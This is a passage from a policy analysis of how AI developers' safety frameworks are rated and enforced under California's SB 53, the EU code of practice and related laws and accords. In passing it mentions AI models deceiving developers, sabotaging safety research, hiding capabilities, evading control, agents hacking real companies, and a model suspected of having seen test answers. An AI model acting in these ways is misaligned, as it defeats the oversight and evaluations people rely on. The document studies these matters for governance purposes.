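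A table with one row for each hazard would do this better than separate columns for coverage and depth. Each row would show whether the company has a threshold, a binding response and an independent check for that hazard. A company that added manipulation to its list without a threshold would add a row of mostly empty cells, which would look worse than the single word "covered". To turn the table into a number, the rater could score each hazard by its weakest component and average the scores across all hazards. Broad would get 10%, since its verification score is 10% for all five hazards. Deep would get 60% for two hazards and nothing for three, an average of 24%.

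This method still rewards a company for adding a hazard, but only to the extent of its commitments on that hazard. A company could respond by lobbying for a reference list that splits up the hazards it handles well. It could also fill the cells with thresholds that are precise but far too high.

### How far companies would go to game a rating

There is no direct evidence that any company has added hazards to its framework to improve a score. Google DeepMind, for example, may have added manipulation because it was worried about that risk. But Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage strong commitments made mainly for reputation. They also found that companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria. The leaders might be able to learn from these companies, or companies with less capable models might find it easier to make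 ambitious promises because they rarely have to act on them.

The Future of Life Institute's index would be harder to game with text, because it also covers incidents and research. But some of its indicators are easy to satisfy. Half of the ten indicators for information sharing concern joining or responding to something, such as signing the EU's code of practice, reporting to the G7 or answering the institute's own survey. An expert can discount a signature that led to nothing, and the lack of fixed weights makes it hard for a company to calculate which of these steps would raise its grade. For the same reason, a company with a bad grade can't calculate how to earn a better one.

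A single standard rating would make companies easier to compare but would also give them one target. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings, arguing that it would lock in an imperfect measure, invite manipulation and discourage research into better ones. The same argument applies to AI safety frameworks, where raters are still working out what to measure. With separate ratings, a company that rewrote its framework to raise its SaferAI rating would gain little on AI Lab Watch unless it also changed what it did.

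Raters can make their scores harder to game without agreeing on a single method. They can publish their criteria but check a random sample of commitments in more detail, lower the score of a company that broke an earlier promise, and score the old and new versions of a framework together whenever a company revises it. Scoring both versions together would have revealed Google DeepMind's loss of detail alongside its gain in coverage. It would also have shown how much of the change in a score came from the company and how much from the raters.

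## Legal enforcement of published frameworks

Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Companies still decide most of what their frameworks say. If a company breaks its own framework, a rater can only lower its score, but the state can take it to court and seek a fine.

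### What SB 53 requires

SB 53's rules on frameworks apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Their main duty is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Because the duty includes "comply with", a company cannot lawfully publish a framework and then ignore it.

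The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
- capability thresholds
- safeguards
- review before release or extensive internal use
- assessment by third parties
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased model weights
- response to safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models

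The topics that SB 53 requires a framework to cover are mostly matters of depth, and a company can no longer leave one out, as four of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study did with outside review. But the law doesn't limit how high a threshold may be or specify how well a safeguard must work. A company could probably meet the requirement on third parties by writing that it consults them when it finds this useful.

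The breadth comes from the definition of catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the whole act, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon.
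- It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition is narrower than it looks. It seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model step by step, because a human is overseeing the model. It also omits harmful manipulation, and it covers automated AI research only as a possible source of risk from internal use. On SaferAI's short list of four hazards, SB 53 would score 50%, or 38% if a rater gave only half credit for cyberattacks.

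A company that violates its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a prohibited false statement. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Even for the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

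### The incentive to promise less

Suppose a company is choosing between "we will have an outside laboratory test every new model before release" and "we may have an outside laboratory test new models". It thinks there is a 10% chance each year that it will want to skip a test, and a 20% chance that the attorney general would find out and win the full penalty. The firm wording then has an expected cost of:

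0.10 × 0.20 × $1,000,000 = $20,000 a year

The company's lawyers have a good reason to prefer the vague "may", because the company can't break a commitment worded that way. Twenty thousand dollars is trivial to a company of this size, but a lawsuit would also bring legal fees, bad publicity and demands for internal emails.

The fine has much less effect once the company has made the firm promise. If waiting for the test would cost $10 million in lost sales, the company would save money by skipping it, even if it were certain to pay a $1 million fine. The attorney general could try to count each model or each day as a separate violation, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. The penalty may therefore weaken companies' written commitments more than it changes their behavior.

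Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For example, Google DeepMind would have to explain why it dropped its "2x" example for AI research, if that counted as a material change. But because the justification can come up to 30 days after the change, a company could relax a rule and release a model before explaining why.

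With each new model, a covered company must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Releasing a model without one, as xAI did with Grok 4 in 2025, would now be a violation. A company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well it follows its framework, so a company that publishes a vague framework can't tell the public that it is strict.

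None of these rules sets a minimum standard. A company that openly promises very little, and does it, complies with SB 53.

The state also has few ways to find out about a breach. A 2025 draft of the bill would have required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of companies' compliance with their own protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted version does not require them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

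SB 53 protects whistleblowers, who may report violations to the attorney general, but its protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a skipped test would have to rely on California's older, general whistleblower law.

Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, so a developer whose model broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone would have to report the break-in only if the damage exceeded $1 billion or the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

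### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public allegation of a breach came less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the framework required extra safeguards at this level and that OpenAI had released the model without them. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

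OpenAI disputed this, saying it needed the safeguards only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

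On OpenAI's reading, whether it met its cybersecurity commitment depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that the model did not, but also that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and was using proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for long-range autonomy because it lists that hazard only for research. This gap in breadth made the cybersecurity commitment much harder to check.

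The case also shows how the law can penalise caution. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High but treated it as High anyway. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the Midas Project would have had no basis for this allegation. A company that wants to limit its legal risk may therefore classify its models later.

OpenAI's reading could be sincere and still be wrong. SB 53's exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to follow the framework. Legislators could discourage ambiguity by borrowing a rule from contract law, under which courts often read unclear standard terms against the party that wrote them. A company whose framework was unclear about when a safeguard applies would then have to follow the stricter reading.

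The California Attorney General's Office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. Its later public action against OpenAI has been over cybersecurity incidents. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office said it was formally investigating the Hugging Face breach and monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

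In mid-November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Scripps News reported that Bonta also called the company a public nuisance (*California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). A nuisance claim is about the danger a company creates, so vague wording in its framework would be a weak defence.

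A similar argument about wording began in July. Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin as saying that an OpenAI model in internal use looked "awfully like" it met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project's founder agreed. OpenAI later named Astra as its first Critical model. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own thresholds, but in practice the company decides first whether a model has crossed one. A prosecutor who disagreed would need evidence from inside the company.

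### The European code of practice

European Union law relies less on how a company words its framework. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to do this. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025, but developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the act.

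The code's chapter on safety and security goes further than SB 53 on both breadth and depth:

| Duty | Type | California's SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address named hazards | Breadth | CBRN weapons, some autonomous crimes including cyberattacks, evading control | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Look for other hazards | Breadth | No | Yes |
| Set capability thresholds | Depth | Company describes its own | Measurable tiers based on what a model can do |
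| Say what risk is acceptable | Depth | No | Yes, with a justification |
| Use outside evaluators | Depth | Company describes its approach | Yes, with exceptions |
| Follow the framework | Depth | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Show others the framework | Depth | Public, with redactions | EU's AI Office, with a public summary if needed |

The code would score 75% on a yes/no count of SaferAI's short list, or 100% if the rater treats automated AI research as part of loss of control. Its requirement that companies look for other hazards matters more than the extra points. No company in SaferAI's study had clearly promised to do this before release, and companies have no reason under SB 53 to add such a promise.

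Acceptance criteria also reduce the incentive to be vague. A company can safely publish a framework under SB 53 that never states how much risk is acceptable, but a signatory to the code that leaves this out has already fallen short of the code's requirements. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework may fall short in this way because it has no tiers for harmful manipulation. The code lets each company choose its own level of acceptable risk, so a signatory could still set its tiers too high, though it has to defend them to a regulator.

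The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these developers on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum for one violation. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

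The Commission fines a company for breaching the AI Act, not for breaking a promise in its framework. A company therefore gains less by promising little, because the Commission can still find that it failed to reduce a systemic risk. But it also has less certainty, because it can follow its framework exactly and still breach the Act.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

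New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois enacted its law, S.B. 315, in 2026.

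If a company uses one framework in all three states, a single broken promise could expose it to three lawsuits. That increases the legal risk of breaking a firm promise, which also makes it riskier to commit to one.

### Separate documents for regulators

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, all four types of CBRN weapon, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It said this would be its framework for SB 53, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. OpenAI did much the same with its Frontier Governance Framework.

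The companies had a practical reason to do this, because their voluntary frameworks don't match the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's policy leaves out cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers cyberattacks, but one causing $5 billion in damage would fall far below its severity threshold and well above California's.

A company that publishes two documents can also choose which of its promises carry a fine. OpenAI left its fivefold threshold for AI progress out of the Frontier Governance Framework. If that is the document that counts under SB 53, OpenAI could probably ignore the threshold without failing to comply with "its own" framework. A court might disagree, since the Preparedness Framework also describes how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk and OpenAI calls it the foundation of its approach.

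The voluntary document still has some legal force. SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If Anthropic promised a safeguard in its Responsible Scaling Policy while planning not to use it, the attorney general could argue that the promise was misleading. A misleading promise is harder to prove than a breach, because the company could reply that it intended to keep the promise when it made it.

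A company could reasonably argue that keeping its voluntary commitments in a separate document from its legally enforceable ones lets it promise more. If Anthropic could be fined for breaking any commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its lawyers would probably remove the most demanding ones. But the public may not notice which promises the state can enforce. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists both documents under one heading.

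Raters should score the documents separately and mark which one the company uses to comply with the law. Anthropic's two documents together would score 75% on SaferAI's short list, compared with 50% for the Responsible Scaling Policy alone. The combined score doesn't show that the credit for cyberattacks comes from one document and the credit for automated AI research from the other.

### Disclosure and verification

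Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated abilities, verified compliance and institutions to check both. It rates the act's alignment with ten principles from 0 to 3. Security, transparency and cooperation score 2 (partial alignment). Safety, accountability, governance, reliability and human-centred design score 1 (vague alignment), and data stewardship and explainability score 0.

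The ratings deserve less weight than the argument. The zeros are for subjects such as the origin of training data, which a law on catastrophic risk was unlikely to cover. Scoring a safety framework against the MIT list has the same weakness. Stanford's earlier *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025), which applied the same principles to the bill, was the unedited output of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

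"Disclosure of intentions" is also too dismissive a description of SB 53. A company that writes "we will test every model before release" and then doesn't has broken the law, whatever it intended. The phrase fits much better when a company writes "may", because it has then disclosed only an intention. Whether SB 53 amounts to more than disclosure therefore depends largely on how companies word their frameworks.

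The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues, makes the case for SB 53. Policymakers who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. The law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it so that government bodies can check their claims.

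So far SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Companies send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, by default every three months, but they write the summaries themselves and can propose a different schedule. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents. They regard SB 53 as a first step, so their position is closer to that of Stanford's critics than the two conclusions suggest.

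Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. The report discloses that one of its writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group at OpenAI.

According to Singer and colleagues, how detailed frameworks should be is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The statute leaves this open. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions, but the final version has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature instead, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. No agency has explicit power to set a minimum level of detail, so to challenge a vague framework, the attorney general would have to argue in court that it does not "describe" the company's approach.

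To produce evidence, a framework should at least be detailed enough for a reader to tell from the report on each new model whether the company did what it promised. For each threshold, it should name the test, the result that counts as crossing the threshold, and the company's response. The company could still withhold its test questions and the design of its misuse filters, which SB 53 lets it redact for security reasons. By this standard, OpenAI's framework should have stated whether the safeguards for High cyber ability depended on autonomy, and how OpenAI would measure autonomy.

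### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

At the federal level, six companies have signed an accord whose commitments Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as voluntary. President Trump published the accord on September 29, 2026, when he hosted AI executives at the White House. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

Most of the promises concern depth. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities has four points and focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Because the commitment is "morally binding", a company that skips its audit would face criticism but no fine. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*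 as a path to self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

The promises could become legally enforceable through California's SB 53. If a company copied the promise of an independent audit into its SB 53 framework, the state attorney general could sue if it failed to hold one. The law also requires each framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", and a practice that six leading developers have endorsed would be hard to leave out. But a company could describe its approach to audits without promising any, so the accord would be enforceable only against signatories that chose to put its promises in their frameworks.

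### State-set minimum standards

California may reduce the companies' freedom to set their own standards. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted the state to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards". Early the next month, the lead sponsors of state frontier AI laws called recent incidents, including AI agents hacking real companies, a "warning shot" (*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, New York State Assembly, 2026).

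In November, the state government recommended that California, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), it also wants mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment, and the power to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These recommendations are not law, but Governor Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

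Minimum requirements set by law would remove much of a company's incentive to be vague. If the law required an outside test before every release, a company would gain nothing by writing that it "may" run one, because it would have to do so anyway. A company that promised more than the minimum would still have a reason to word those extra promises loosely.

However, the state could choose the wrong minimum or be slow to change it. The American Enterprise Institute prefers mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against writing a particular cyber test into law, since OpenAI had to replace one of its own cyber tests when it suspected that Astra had seen the answers. It is a weaker argument against requiring every company to state its thresholds, have them independently checked, and publish the result.
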